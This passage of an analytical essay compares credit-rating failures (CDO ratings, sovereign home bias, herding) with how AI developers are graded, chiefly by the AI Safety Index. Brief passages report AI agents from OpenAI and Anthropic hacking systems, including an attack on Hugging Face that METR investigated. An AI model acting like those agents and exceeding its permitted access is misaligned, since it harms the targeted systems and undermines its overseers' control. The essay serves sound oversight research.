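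Coval and colleagues then simulated a more realistic deal. Each pool held 100 bonds with a 5% chance of default within five years and a correlation of 0.2, and investors recovered half the value of any bond that defaulted. The bottom tranche absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool, the middle tranche losses from 6% to 12%, and the top tranche anything beyond that. The economists also combined the middle tranches of 40 pools into a CDO, which they divided in the same way. The table shows the rating each tranche would deserve, leaving out pluses and minuses, if the original estimates were wrong.

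| Actual conditions | Top tranche of a pool | Middle tranche of a pool | Middle tranche of the CDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Correlation of 0.4 | A | BB | B |
| Correlation of 0.6 | BBB | B | C |
| 7.5% chance of default | AAA | B | BBB |
| 10% chance of default | A | CCC | Below the scale |

If each bond's chance of default were 10% instead of 5%, the CDO's middle tranche would lose half its expected value. The top tranche of a simple pool would drop to an A rating but lose only about 0.01%. This fits what happened after 2007, when triple-A mortgage securities lost little on average but CDOs built from the lower tranches lost heavily.

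The rating scale was also finer than the data could support. Fitch's CDO model used yearly default rates of 0.02% for AAA bonds and 0.75% for bonds at the bottom of investment grade, with eight grades in between. To choose between AA+ and AA, an analyst had to distinguish 0.06% from 0.09%. Large-scale subprime lending was recent, so there was little history to estimate from, and many pools combined mortgages from the same areas and years, which made simultaneous defaults more likely. CDOs backed by other structured products, the design most sensitive to error, grew from 2.6% of all CDOs in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

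AI safeguards can fail together too. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), a proposed marking scheme for developers' safety plans, gives credit for using several complementary protections. Two filters that each miss 10% of dangerous requests would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if the same requests got past both. A rater that tests each filter separately can't tell these cases apart, so it has to attack both at once.

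### Adjustments outside the model

A credit agency's model calculated how much of a CDO qualified for triple-A, but the agency could then approve a larger share. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the two figures for 916 CDOs rated by a leading agency. An earlier draft (Griffin and Tang, 2009) reported that 84% of the adjustments enlarged the triple-A tranche. The average adjustment added 12.1% of the CDO's total value to that tranche.

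The agency made the largest upward adjustments to the weakest deals. In the fifth of CDOs where the model allowed the smallest triple-A tranches, it allowed an average of 42.6% of the deal to be rated triple-A, but the agency approved 69.4%. In the fifth where the model allowed the largest, the agency approved 85.3%, which was close to the model's figure.

Analysts can have good reasons to overrule a model, such as a CDO's experienced manager or insurance that the model leaves out. But Griffin and Tang found that such factors did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments were also downgraded more severely later, whereas we would expect the opposite if the analysts had spotted strengths that the model left out.

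The agency also departed from its own definition of triple-A. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the CDOs it rated triple-A met only its AA standard for default risk. Allowing for both departures, the average triple-A tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. The 2009 draft estimates that investors would have valued the 916 CDOs at about $86 billion less with the lower ratings.

Commercial pressure may explain some of this. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that agencies adjusted their results upwards when a competitor made more lenient assumptions. S&P and Moody's often disagreed about default correlations, and even asset quality, yet they usually approved triple-A tranches of the same size. But investors who relied on the agency's published standards would have misjudged these CDOs even if every analyst had acted in good faith.

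Griffin and Tang could measure the adjustments only because they had the model's results. The AI Safety Index has no such baseline because its reviewers go straight from the evidence to a letter grade, using their own weights. The Future of Life Institute could calculate a simple score from the 37 indicators and publish it beside the reviewers' grades. Reviewers could still depart from it, but readers would see how often and for which companies.

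### The same letter for different risks

S&P Global gives a five-year default rate of 3.49% for structured products rated AAA, about ten times the 0.34% rate for companies rated AAA. Yet credit agencies have long presented their grades as comparable across markets, and S&P's president told Congress in 2011 that "we have always had one scale".

*Credit ratings across asset classes* (2017), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and John Hund, examines Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. The Review of Finance, which published it, summarizes the results for bonds rated A. The last column gives the accuracy ratio for all grades. Like S&P's Gini ratio, it is higher when the ratings ranked borrowers better.

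| Type of borrower or bond | Share of A-rated bonds that defaulted | Accuracy ratio, all grades |
|---|---|---|
| US cities and other municipal borrowers | 0% | 0.44 |
| National governments | 0% | 0.36 |
| Companies outside finance | 0.51% | 0.40 |
| Financial companies | 4.13% | 0.30 |
| Structured products | 26.97% | 0.16 |

An investor who treated all A-rated bonds alike would have badly underestimated the risk of structured products, and a regulator who did so would have required banks to hold too little capital against them. The zero default rate for national governments understates their risk because the data stop in 2010. Greece defaulted in February 2012, three years after S&P had rated it A-.

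Cornaggia and her co-authors attribute the gaps to differences in the agencies' incentives and in the underlying risks. They argue that the pattern can't be explained only by how hard the risks are to assess, because municipal and national governments are also hard to assess and their ratings were the least inflated. The inflated grades tended to be in the markets that earned the agencies the most money at the time.

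Equal default rates would not have made the grades fully comparable either. Coval and colleagues point out that a rating gives the chance or size of a loss but not the conditions in which the loss is likely to occur. Suppose a fund holds 100 bonds that each have a 1% chance of failing this year. If each bond depends on a different local event, such as a hurricane in one town, the fund will probably lose no more than one or two bonds. If all of them fail only in a severe recession, the fund has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing everything. Top CDO tranches were more like the bonds that fail in a recession.

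A grade based on how often things go wrong would not show the same kind of difference between two AI developers. They might fail equally often, but one might sell separate products to a few customers while the other runs a single model inside thousands of businesses. A flaw in that model could affect all of those businesses on the same day.

### Checking credit ratings against defaults

Agencies check their grades mainly with default tables and accuracy ratios. One way to calculate an accuracy ratio is to pair every borrower that defaulted with every borrower that kept paying. A pair scores 1 if the defaulter had the lower grade, 0 if the grades were equal and −1 if the defaulter had the higher grade. The ratio is the average score. If five borrowers are rated A, BBB, BB, B and CCC, and the BB and CCC borrowers default, there are six pairs. The CCC borrower had a lower grade than all three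 borrowers that kept paying, which adds 3. The BB borrower had a lower grade than two of them and a higher grade than one, which adds a net 1. The ratio is 4 divided by 6, or 67%.

The ratio would still be 67% if the agency had rated every borrower two categories higher. That kind of inflation shows up only in a table of default rates by rating category, and only if the table covers enough defaults.

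Companies default often enough to provide useful tests of their credit ratings. S&P Global Ratings counted 145 corporate defaults in 2024 alone. By contrast, it counted only 29 governments with a public S&P rating that defaulted between 1999 and 2024, though half of them did so more than once. S&P has rated the foreign-currency debt of only 164 governments since 1975, and few countries are left to add.

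Sovereign default rates rest on so few cases that a single default can change them substantially. The three-year default rate of 0.21% for A-rated governments corresponds to one default in about 480 observations, so one more would double it. Many of those observations also overlap, because S&P counts the same country again every year. On local-currency debt, the fifteen-year default rate was higher for A-rated governments (9.19%) than for BBB-rated ones (4.02%). S&P notes that the A category includes the defaults of Greece, Cyprus and Barbados.

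When only a few governments hold a grade, the absence of defaults among them does not prove that the grade is accurate. Suppose 20 governments hold a top grade, but each has a 10% chance of defaulting within ten years, which is far too high for that grade. If defaults are independent, there is still a 12% chance that none of the 20 defaults and the agency's record looks perfect. With 1,000 companies, an error that large would almost certainly show up in the record.

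### Why AI safety grades are harder to check

Sovereign analysts know what would count as a default, but raters of AI developers have no agreed equivalent. A catastrophe caused by AI would be an obvious candidate, but a rating system that can be tested only by catastrophes is of little use. Smaller incidents are more common, but the number recorded depends on how many people use a developer's models, what the models can do and how much the developer reports.

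The hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents shows the difficulty. Judged only by the number of reported incidents, the AI Safety Index would have seemed to rank developers in reverse order. But these two companies also had some of the most capable agents, and both disclosed what had happened. A developer with weaker agents would have had fewer chances of such an incident, and a more secretive one might not have reported it. To test the index fairly, a researcher would have to account for differences in capability and disclosure.

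The record is also short. The Future of Life Institute published its first index in November 2024, covering six companies. Five of the eight companies graded in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions received a different overall grade the second time. By comparison, S&P changes about 22% of its foreign-currency sovereign ratings in an average year. Some of the changes in AI developers' grades may reflect different indicators or different judgments by reviewers, but the developers also change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, as a developer adjusts its model or the software around it.

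If an agency gives a government an A rating and the government defaults five years later, researchers can ask what the analysts missed. In the same five years, an AI developer may have replaced all its models and rewritten its safety policy, so nobody could tell whether the original grade was wrong or the company had changed.

### How averaging affects the AI Safety Index

In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, a B for governance, a B- for both current harms and safety frameworks, a C+ for risk assessment and a D+ for existential safety. On the university scale, a B+ is worth 3.3 and a D+ is worth 1.3, which average to 2.3, or a C+. That was also Anthropic's overall grade. In that overall grade, strong disclosure had offset weak preparation for controlling very capable AI.

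If Anthropic had scored as badly on information sharing as on existential safety, its overall score would have been about a third of a point lower, roughly the difference between one grade and the next. Disclosure helps safety because outsiders can find flaws that the company missed. But it can't stop a model that the company has lost control of, so it is strange that a point for disclosure fully makes up for a missing point on control.

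The institute could instead cap a company's overall grade at the grade of its weakest domain, or at two steps above it (a D+ in the weakest domain would allow at most a C overall). The table applies both rules to the summer 2026 grades.

| Company | Published grade | Capped at weakest domain | Capped at two steps above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | C |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C- |
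| Meta | D+ | F | D |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Under the strict cap, six companies would fail. Meta would get the same grade as Mistral despite scoring higher in five of the six domains, and improving in those five would not raise its grade. Overall grades would also depend almost entirely on existential safety, so one harsh or lenient reviewer in that domain could change a company's overall grade.

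The looser cap keeps most of the distinctions and still prevents a company with a serious weakness from earning a high grade. It would improve on the plain average, though the choice of two steps is arbitrary. A business or legislator worried about one danger should look at the grade for that domain, which no averaging rule affects.

### Policy, disclosure and behaviour

Even a domain grade can mix several kinds of evidence. A developer may have a strict written policy and publish a lot about its work, yet still release unsafe models. Separate grades for policy, disclosure and behaviour would show this mismatch.

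| Grade | Main question | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Would the plan work if the developer followed it? | Safety frameworks, whistleblowing rules | The developer may ignore or weaken the plan |
| Disclosure | How much can outsiders see? | Technical documents, incident reports, survey answers | An open developer may still be unsafe |
| Observed behaviour | What do the developer and its models do? | Tests, incidents, release decisions | Tests may miss problems that appear in real use |

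Policy and behaviour need separate grades because a single average would not show which of the two a company needs to fix. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but reports that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company. Meta therefore needs to change how it treats critics. Alibaba's models did better than expected on safety benchmarks, but the company has published no safety framework and needs to write one.

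*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* similarly separates three questions: whether a plan would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can tell. To judge whether a plan would work, graders look for a clear account of how each measure reduces risk, evidence for that account, and agreement among experts. They also ask whether the plan leaves a margin for error and whether the company has tested it against worst-case scenarios.

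Graders mark each of the rubric's seven criteria from A to F. The weaknesses listed with the rubric include giving every criterion the same weight, although some probably matter more than others. Many criteria are also hard to measure objectively, so graders may disagree and may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart. Three broad grades might therefore reflect what graders can distinguish more accurately than six.

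A behaviour grade should count most because it is closest to what the public cares about, but it is the hardest to produce from public documents. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differed from those companies' conduct, and it called stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice. Yet company statements and policies remain a large part of the institute's evidence.

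### How much evidence lies behind a conclusion

A grade gives a rater's conclusion but doesn't show how thoroughly the rater investigated. A rater could report "no serious problems found" after an afternoon reading a company's website or after six months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference clear.

At level 1, auditors examine one AI system for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the developer. Brundage and colleagues think current outside assessments reach this level at best. At level 2, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the developer's statements and examine the company as a whole, including how it uses models internally. Level 3 goes further on each of these points. At level 4, auditors check continuously and can rule out significant deception by the developer. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet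 feasible, partly because some of the necessary techniques don't exist. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The levels measure the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the developer. A company that passes a level 1 audit might be more dangerous than one that fails a level 2 audit. Customers could easily mistake a higher level for a better result, so an auditor should always publish the level and its conclusion together. The AI Safety Index would not qualify for any level, because its reviewers have almost no confidential information.

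Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. An auditor might conclude that a particular version of a model, with particular safeguards, gives no significant help to someone building a biological weapon. If the developer then retrained the model or removed a safeguard, the finding would lapse until someone repeated the tests. Findings about slower-moving matters, such as who can stop a release, could last longer.

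### What raters could publish now

A rater can't test this year's grades against the next twenty years of disasters, but it can make smaller claims that events will soon confirm or refute. Raters could publish:

- Dated forecasts of incidents, with a probability, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether the incident happened.
- Predictions of how a model will perform when a second team repeats a test.
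- The model versions and policies that each grade covers, and the changes that would make it lapse.
- Every departure from the published method, with the score before and after.
- The spread of reviewers' grades, which the Future of Life Institute could show without naming anyone.
- A permanent archive of old grades, including any that the rater has corrected or withdrawn.

Forecasts would provide the most direct test. Several raters could each estimate, for ten new models, the chance that an independent team will get past the safeguards within 30 days of release. A common way to score such forecasts is to count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, subtract the forecast, square the difference and average the results, so lower scores are better. If the team succeeded with two of the ten, a rater that said 50% for every model would score 0.25. One that said 20% for every model would score 0.16,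 because 20% matches the overall success rate. One that said 60% for the two models the team got past and 10% for the others would score 0.04. Unlike an accuracy ratio, this score penalizes a rater that ranks the models correctly but is too optimistic about all of them.

A rater should check its forecasts against tests by independent teams or public events, such as a recall, a court ruling or a change to a published policy. If it relies on incidents that developers report themselves, a developer can improve its apparent record by reporting fewer. A rater could also protect its score by favouring easy questions, so someone else should choose the questions and give every rater the same ones.

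Forecasting breaches of safeguards well doesn't show that a rater can judge the risk of a loss of control, which is much more serious, but a rater that can't forecast breaches deserves little trust on harder questions. Even this evidence would take time to build up. Twenty questions a year about each of nine developers would give 180 results, but they wouldn't all be independent, because one careless release could settle several questions about the same company.

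## Bias and herding among raters

Until raters have built up a record of forecasts, their grades for AI developers will rest largely on judgment, as sovereign ratings always have. Even when no money is involved, that judgment can be wrong because a rater favors people it knows and trusts, or follows other raters instead of its own evidence.

### How much of a sovereign rating is judgment

In *Determinants and Impact of Sovereign Credit Ratings*, Cantor and Packer (1996) tried to predict the grades that Moody's and S&P had given 49 governments in September 1995. They used eight facts about each country: income per person, economic growth, inflation, the budget balance, the current account balance, foreign debt, whether the International Monetary Fund (IMF) classed it as industrialized, and whether it had defaulted since 1970. Their formula explained more than 90% of the variation in the average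 of the two agencies' grades, with a typical error of about 1.2 notches and no error above three.

The formula captured large differences between countries much better than small ones. It separated Germany from Uruguay, but it put only about 70% of countries in the right broad letter category.

Committee judgment accounts for much of the remaining 1.2 notches, though some of that judgment reflects facts the formula leaves out. The formula rated Hong Kong almost three notches higher than the agencies did. Hong Kong was due to return to Chinese rule in 1997, a risk that none of the eight statistics measured, and a committee would have been careless to ignore it. The agencies also weighed the same facts differently. A past default lowered a government's rating by about 2.6 notches at S&P and 1.5 at Moody's. Even so, the two agencies gave 28 of the 49 governments the same grade and differed by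 only one notch on most of the others.

People outside the committee may also influence its judgment. The European Union's markets regulator, ESMA (2013), investigated how Fitch, Moody's and S&P rated governments and found shortcomings in independence, confidentiality, the timing of announcements and staffing. Its concerns included the role of senior managers and the responsibilities given to junior and newly hired analysts. Carrier Management (2013) reported that the regulator also criticized the agencies for delays in publishing rating changes, which give leaks more time to spread. From January 2014, EU law required agencies to publish sovereign rating changes on dates set in advance. ESMA did not determine whether any agency had broken the rules, and its findings don't show that any particular rating was wrong.

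### Agencies favour countries like their own

In June 2013 Moody's rated the United States AAA, while the Chinese agency Dagong rated it five notches lower, at A. In *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings* (2017), Fuchs and Gehring tested whether such gaps are systematic, using the ratings that nine agencies from six countries gave up to 143 governments between 1990 and 2013. They estimated how each country's economy and politics affected its grade, then checked whether agencies rated countries close to home higher or lower than those factors predicted.

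The average agency rated its home country 0.95 notches higher than its treatment of other countries would justify. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, this advantage grew to 1.7 notches, and countries that shared an official language with the agency's home gained about 0.8 notches. Countries also received slightly higher ratings when banks from the agency's home country had lent them more money.

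Language explained most of the home advantage, which shrank and was no longer statistically significant once Fuchs and Gehring controlled for linguistic distance. Ethnic and racial distance had no detectable effect, and there was only weak evidence that political alliances had one. The bias also didn't depend on whether the government had asked for its rating, so it doesn't look like a favour to a client.

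Fuchs and Gehring think that trust explains this bias better than the more innocent possibility that analysts know more about countries whose language they speak. Agencies with a local office showed the same bias, and agencies were, if anything, slower than foreign ones to react to changes in their own country. For the German agency Feri, the researchers added survey data on how much Germans trust people from other European countries. The effect of language then disappeared, and countries that Germans trusted more received higher grades. This test covers only one agency and a limited set of countries, so trust is the most plausible explanation but not an established one.

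If trust is the cause, a rater can be biased without noticing it. An analyst may hear two finance ministers make the same promise to cut spending and believe the one who seems familiar. A similar bias could affect AI evaluators, who must often decide how far to believe a developer's account of its own safeguards. Many evaluators trained, worked or socialized with the staff of some developers but have never met the staff of others. Nobody has tested whether this affects their findings. The sovereign evidence suggests that more access to a developer would not necessarily correct such a bias, since local offices did not correct it in credit analysts.

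### The dispute over African ratings

African governments have made the most sustained complaint of bias. They argue that the three big agencies have few analysts on the continent, misread its economies and so raise its borrowing costs. *Lowering the Cost of Borrowing in Africa* (2023), from the United Nations Development Programme, gives the best-known figure in the dispute. It puts the cost of flawed ratings at $74.5 billion, made up as follows.

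| Type of bond | Excess interest, total | New borrowing forgone | Excess interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local-currency bonds, 13 countries | $14.2 billion | $30.9 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Foreign-currency bonds, 16 countries | $13.8 billion | $15.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Both | $28.1 billion | $46.4 billion | $3.1 billion |

More than half of the total is money that governments could have borrowed and would have had to repay. The excess interest is about $3 billion a year. Yet in the UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Africa launches credit rating agency to address financing challenges* (2026), the commission's deputy head put the cost at about $75 billion a year in excess interest alone. If that figure comes from the earlier estimate, it overstates the yearly interest more than twentyfold.

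The estimate also doesn't measure bias against Africa. UNDP compared the agencies' grades with scores from an algorithm that relies mostly on economic statistics, and called the differences "non-systematic". One agency might rate a country too low while another rated it too high. Chatham House's *Why an African Credit Rating Agency isn’t a good idea* (2025) adds that the algorithm's scores were never meant to be the most accurate measure of default risk. A gap between a rating and the algorithm's score may come from an error in either one.

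The agencies deny any bias. S&P's head of sovereign ratings said, "we don't treat anybody different", according to Bloomberg's *S&P rejects Africa ratings bias claims* (2025). In Reuters' *How Africa's 'ticket' to prosperity fuelled a debt bomb*, Fitch's Jan Friederich replied that critics wrongly assume all regions carry similar risks. Reuters asked officials from four countries for evidence of bias and received none.

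Moody's has offered the most useful reply, because it can be tested. If the agency rated African governments too harshly, those rated B, for example, should default less often than B-rated governments elsewhere. The Institute for Security Studies' *Can an African Credit Rating Agency overcome investor scepticism?* reports that Moody's examined 40 years of defaults and found no such difference.

This is good evidence against a large bias but weak evidence against a small one. Suppose B-rated governments outside Africa default at a rate of 2.6% a year, while African ones default at 2% because they are rated slightly too low. Over 20 years, 20 African governments would have about eight defaults instead of the expected ten, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. The Institute for Security Studies notes that a study by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and the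 Leibniz Institute for Economic Research found a bias of between half a notch and one notch. A bias of that size could exist without showing up clearly in the default record.

Some of the dispute is about which criteria are fair. The German study objects that agencies give so much weight to income per person that most African countries would have to become as rich as Mauritius to gain one notch. But income per person was one of the strongest predictors in Cantor and Packer's formula, and poorer governments do have less to tax, so the criterion could be accurate even though it lowers ratings across Africa. The case for bias is stronger where agencies apply a criterion unevenly. UNCTAD's *Credit rating agencies, developing countries and bias* (2025) finds that agencies attach great importance to developing countries' currency reserves and almost none to those of rich countries. Rich countries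 can often borrow in their own currencies, which may justify some of that difference. UNCTAD concludes that judgment leaves a lot of room for bias but that systematic bias is hard to prove.

Higher ratings might not reduce borrowing costs much. Investors charge governments in sub-Saharan Africa more than similarly rated governments elsewhere. Chatham House cites a 2023 IMF paper that found this gap disappeared after accounting for problems such as poor budget transparency and weak financial sectors. In Senegal, a new government revealed some $11 billion of hidden public debt, about a third of the country's annual output. Lenders who fear such surprises will charge more regardless of the rating.

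The African Union launched its alternative, the Africa Credit Rating Agency, in Mauritius on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *AU-mandated Africa Credit Rating Agency officially launched in Mauritius* (2026) reports that governments cannot own shares in it. Private investors will own it, and its ratings business is meant to pay for itself. allAfrica's *African Union Names Sifiso Falala Interim CEO of Credit Rating Agency* (2026) reports that its interim chief executive founded a South African agency that already rates governments. Only 32 of the African Union's 55 members have a rating from any of the big three, so the new agency could be most useful in the other 23.

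A month after the launch, Orucho (2026) reported in *Investors will have the final say on Africa’s new credit rating agency* that experts think the agency's effect will depend on whether investors trust its grades. The chairperson of the African Union's commission has himself warned that the agency alone won't greatly reduce the cost of capital. Scope, a European agency that began issuing ratings in 2012 after similar complaints about the American firms, is a discouraging precedent. The Institute for Security Studies puts Scope's share of the world market below 1%.

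Private ownership protects the agency from orders by finance ministers, but the home bias that Fuchs and Gehring found did not depend on such orders. Their results suggest that analysts in Mauritius will probably be somewhat generous to African governments, just as analysts in New York are generous to the United States. Investors could still learn from the agency if they compared its reasons with those of the other three.

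### When agreement counts as evidence

A second rater is useful only if it adds something to the first. Two raters may publish the same grade because one copied the other, because both relied on the same evidence, or because both responded correctly to the same event. Every agency should downgrade a government that stops paying its bondholders, and doing so isn't herding. Agencies can also make the same mistake without copying each other, as they would have if they had all relied on Senegal's inaccurate official debt figures.

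Suppose an AI developer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each rater judges correctly 80% of the time. A favourable grade is four times as likely for a safe developer as for an unsafe one, so it raises the chance that the developer is safe from 50% to 80%. A second favourable grade from an independent rater multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or a 94% chance. If the second rater copied the first, the chance stays at 80%.

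| How the second rater works | Chance the developer is safe after two favourable grades |
|---|---|
| Independently | 94% |
| Copies the first rater half the time | 86% |
| Always copies the first rater | 80% |
| Reads the same document and makes the same mistakes | 80% |

Shared evidence can therefore be as damaging as copying, even when both raters are honest and work hard. A reader who sees only the two grades can't tell which row applies.

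Copying can also be a sensible choice for each rater. Suppose the first two raters worked independently and both published favourable grades. A third rater's own evidence is unfavourable, but the two earlier opinions outweigh it, and the rater should still put the chance that the developer is safe at 80%. So it publishes a favourable grade too, and later raters would do the same for the same reason. If the developer is unsafe, there is a 4% chance that the first two raters were both wrong (20% of 20%), in which case all later raters repeat the mistake and their doubts never become public.

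Raters are also tempted to herd because being wrong alone would make them look incompetent, whereas they can excuse a shared mistake by saying that nobody saw the problem coming.

### Which agencies follow which

*Leads and Lags in Sovereign Credit Ratings* (Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2010) studied the order in which five agencies changed governments' grades. After one agency downgraded a government, the others became much more likely to downgrade it and much less likely to upgrade it. S&P depended least on the other agencies' actions, and Moody's tended to move first on upgrades. The two Japanese agencies usually followed the larger ones, though they sometimes downgraded before Moody's did.

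This order of events fits copying, but it also fits S&P simply reacting faster to the same news. To show copying, a researcher needs to find that agencies respond to each other's grades even after accounting for the evidence they share. That is difficult with sovereign ratings because downgrades often come during a crisis that every agency is watching.

*Herding Behavior and Rating Convergence among Credit Rating Agencies* (2015), by Lugo, Croce and Faff, examined downgrades of mortgage securities during the subprime crisis. It found that agencies' decisions were linked to their competitors' earlier ones. Fitch, the smallest of the big three and the one with the weakest reputation, moved towards Moody's and S&P more than they moved towards Fitch. This uneven pattern is better evidence of herding than the fact that all three downgraded at once, because if they had only been reacting to the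 same bad news about mortgages, Fitch would have had less reason to keep moving towards the other two.

When agencies follow one another, an investor who waits for a second agency to confirm a grade learns less than they would from two independent ratings. A grade that Fitch published before the other agencies carried more new information than the same grade published after them.

### Raters that barely agree

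Raters of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance have the opposite problem to herding. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of them. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation for credit ratings was 0.92.

They traced 56% of the disagreement to differences in measurement. For example, one rater might judge a company's treatment of its workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Another 38% came from differences in scope, as when one rater counts lobbying and another leaves it out. Differences in the weights raters gave each topic, which critics often argue about, caused only 6%.

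Berg and his co-authors also found a rater effect. A rater that scored a company well on one topic tended to score it well on others, as if its general opinion of the company had influenced each score. The AI Safety Index may have the same problem, because its reviewers know which company they are grading and can grade several domains. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic leads in five of the six domains. Anthropic may deserve to lead in them, but a reviewer who admired its research could also have read its governance documents more generously.

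ESG raters copy one another far less than credit agencies seem to, but their independence has not given investors a clear answer about companies, since several opinions help only if the raters are trying to measure the same thing. A fund manager can usually find one rater who approves of a company, and a company that one rater criticizes can point to another.

### How the AI indices rank the same companies

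Eight developers appear in both the summer 2026 AI Safety Index and Stanford's 2025 transparency index.

| Developer | AI Safety Index score (out of 4.3) | Place among the eight | Transparency score (out of 100) | Place among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 46 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 35 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 41 | 2 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 31 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 5 | 26 | 6 |
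| xAI | 0.65 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 7 | 32 | 4 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 8 | 18 | 7 |

The two orders are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.79. They differ most on DeepSeek, which publishes detailed technical papers but no safety framework. SaferAI's July 2025 round covered five of these companies and also put Anthropic first (35%) and OpenAI second (33%), followed by Meta (22%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%).

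These three results in Anthropic's favor are not independent, because all three indices depend on what developers publish. Stanford scores disclosure directly, SaferAI scores published safety frameworks, and the AI Safety Index gives a sixth of its total to each of those subjects. Disclosure also affects the index's other four domains, since reviewers can't give much credit for a safety test that nobody outside the company knows about. A developer that hired ten people to write better documentation would probably rise in all three indices, even if its models became no safer.

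The raters also borrow from one another. Earlier editions of the AI Safety Index used safety benchmarks from the Stanford centre that compiles the transparency index. None of the seven reviewers for the Safety Index's summer 2026 edition is an author of the transparency index. But four of them (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell) also graded companies for the first Safety Index in 2024, so its successive editions are not independent opinions either.

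There is no evidence that any of these raters copied another's grades. They used the same documents, which is enough to explain why their grades are similar. The best second opinion on a published safety framework would therefore come from a rater that ignores published documents and tests how the models behave, as the tracker launched in December 2026 tries to do.

The indices also show some of the confusion found among ESG raters. IBM scores highest on Stanford's transparency index but isn't in the AI Safety Index, which Anthropic leads, so a newspaper could truthfully describe either company as the leader in responsible AI.

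### A rater that also campaigns

The Future of Life Institute is not neutral about the industry. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in 2025 it organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Some of its reviewers also campaign. Revanur founded Encode, which advocates AI regulation, and Krueger, who founded the organization Evitable, describes the companies' lack of progress on safety plans as "scandalous".

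Campaigning and grading overlap most where the index assesses political conduct. One indicator concerns lobbying, and the institute advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated commitments to safety. A company that opposes a law the institute supports could therefore lose marks. That may be fair if the company had publicly promised to support such rules, but it is harder to defend if the company just thinks the law is badly written.

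In the institute's favour, it publishes its evidence and leaves the grading to outside volunteers, whom it names. Donors don't appear to have bought good grades. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and xAI still got a failing grade. Consumer groups also campaign for stricter rules on the products they test, and readers can use their results without sharing their politics. But the institute's staff choose the indicators, the companies and the reviewers, and those choices can shape the results.

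The published scores allow a rough test of how much the institute's outlook affects its grades. People who doubt that AI could escape human control will object most to the Existential Safety domain. Without it, Anthropic's overall grade would rise from C+ to B- and OpenAI's from C to C+, while Google DeepMind would keep its C. The companies would stay in the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba, which are almost level, might swap places. A reader who rejects the institute's view of existential risk should therefore find the grades too harsh, but has little reason to think the wrong companies came first.

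This test can't detect an outlook that affects all six domains equally. To detect one, readers would need grades from people who disagree with the institute about AI risk.

### Close ties among evaluators

Critics have faulted other evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence to do the most good and often regard advanced AI as a grave danger. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that individuals at METR have faced this criticism and have been accused of being too close to the companies they examine. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR.

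METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and close-knit and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to judging its models.

These replies answer some of the criticism. If Christiano joined afterwards, the investigator's spouse was not helping to govern the company during the investigation. A reader might still ask whether the couple knew that the appointment was likely, which a published date can't settle. The argument from expertise is right that few people can investigate an AI agent's behaviour without having worked near one. This explains why such ties are common, but it doesn't show that they are harmless.

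The two charges against METR also imply opposite biases. Someone who fears AI might exaggerate a model's dangers, while someone with friends at the company might play them down. These biases won't reliably cancel out. Fuchs and Gehring's results suggest that evaluators who share a developer's worldview may be strict about AI in general but too trusting of that developer's intentions. Critics have not produced evidence that this happened in any METR report.

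Replacing these evaluators would bring in people with different leanings. Some White House officials and AI executives want alternatives to the existing safety groups, and Curi mentions contractors such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI complains that many current evaluations focus on performance and neglect matters such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. A contractor may care less about the loss of human control and more about whether a product works for its customer. Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would give them a strong incentive to find faults but also a reason to exaggerate them.

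### Safeguards against bias and herding

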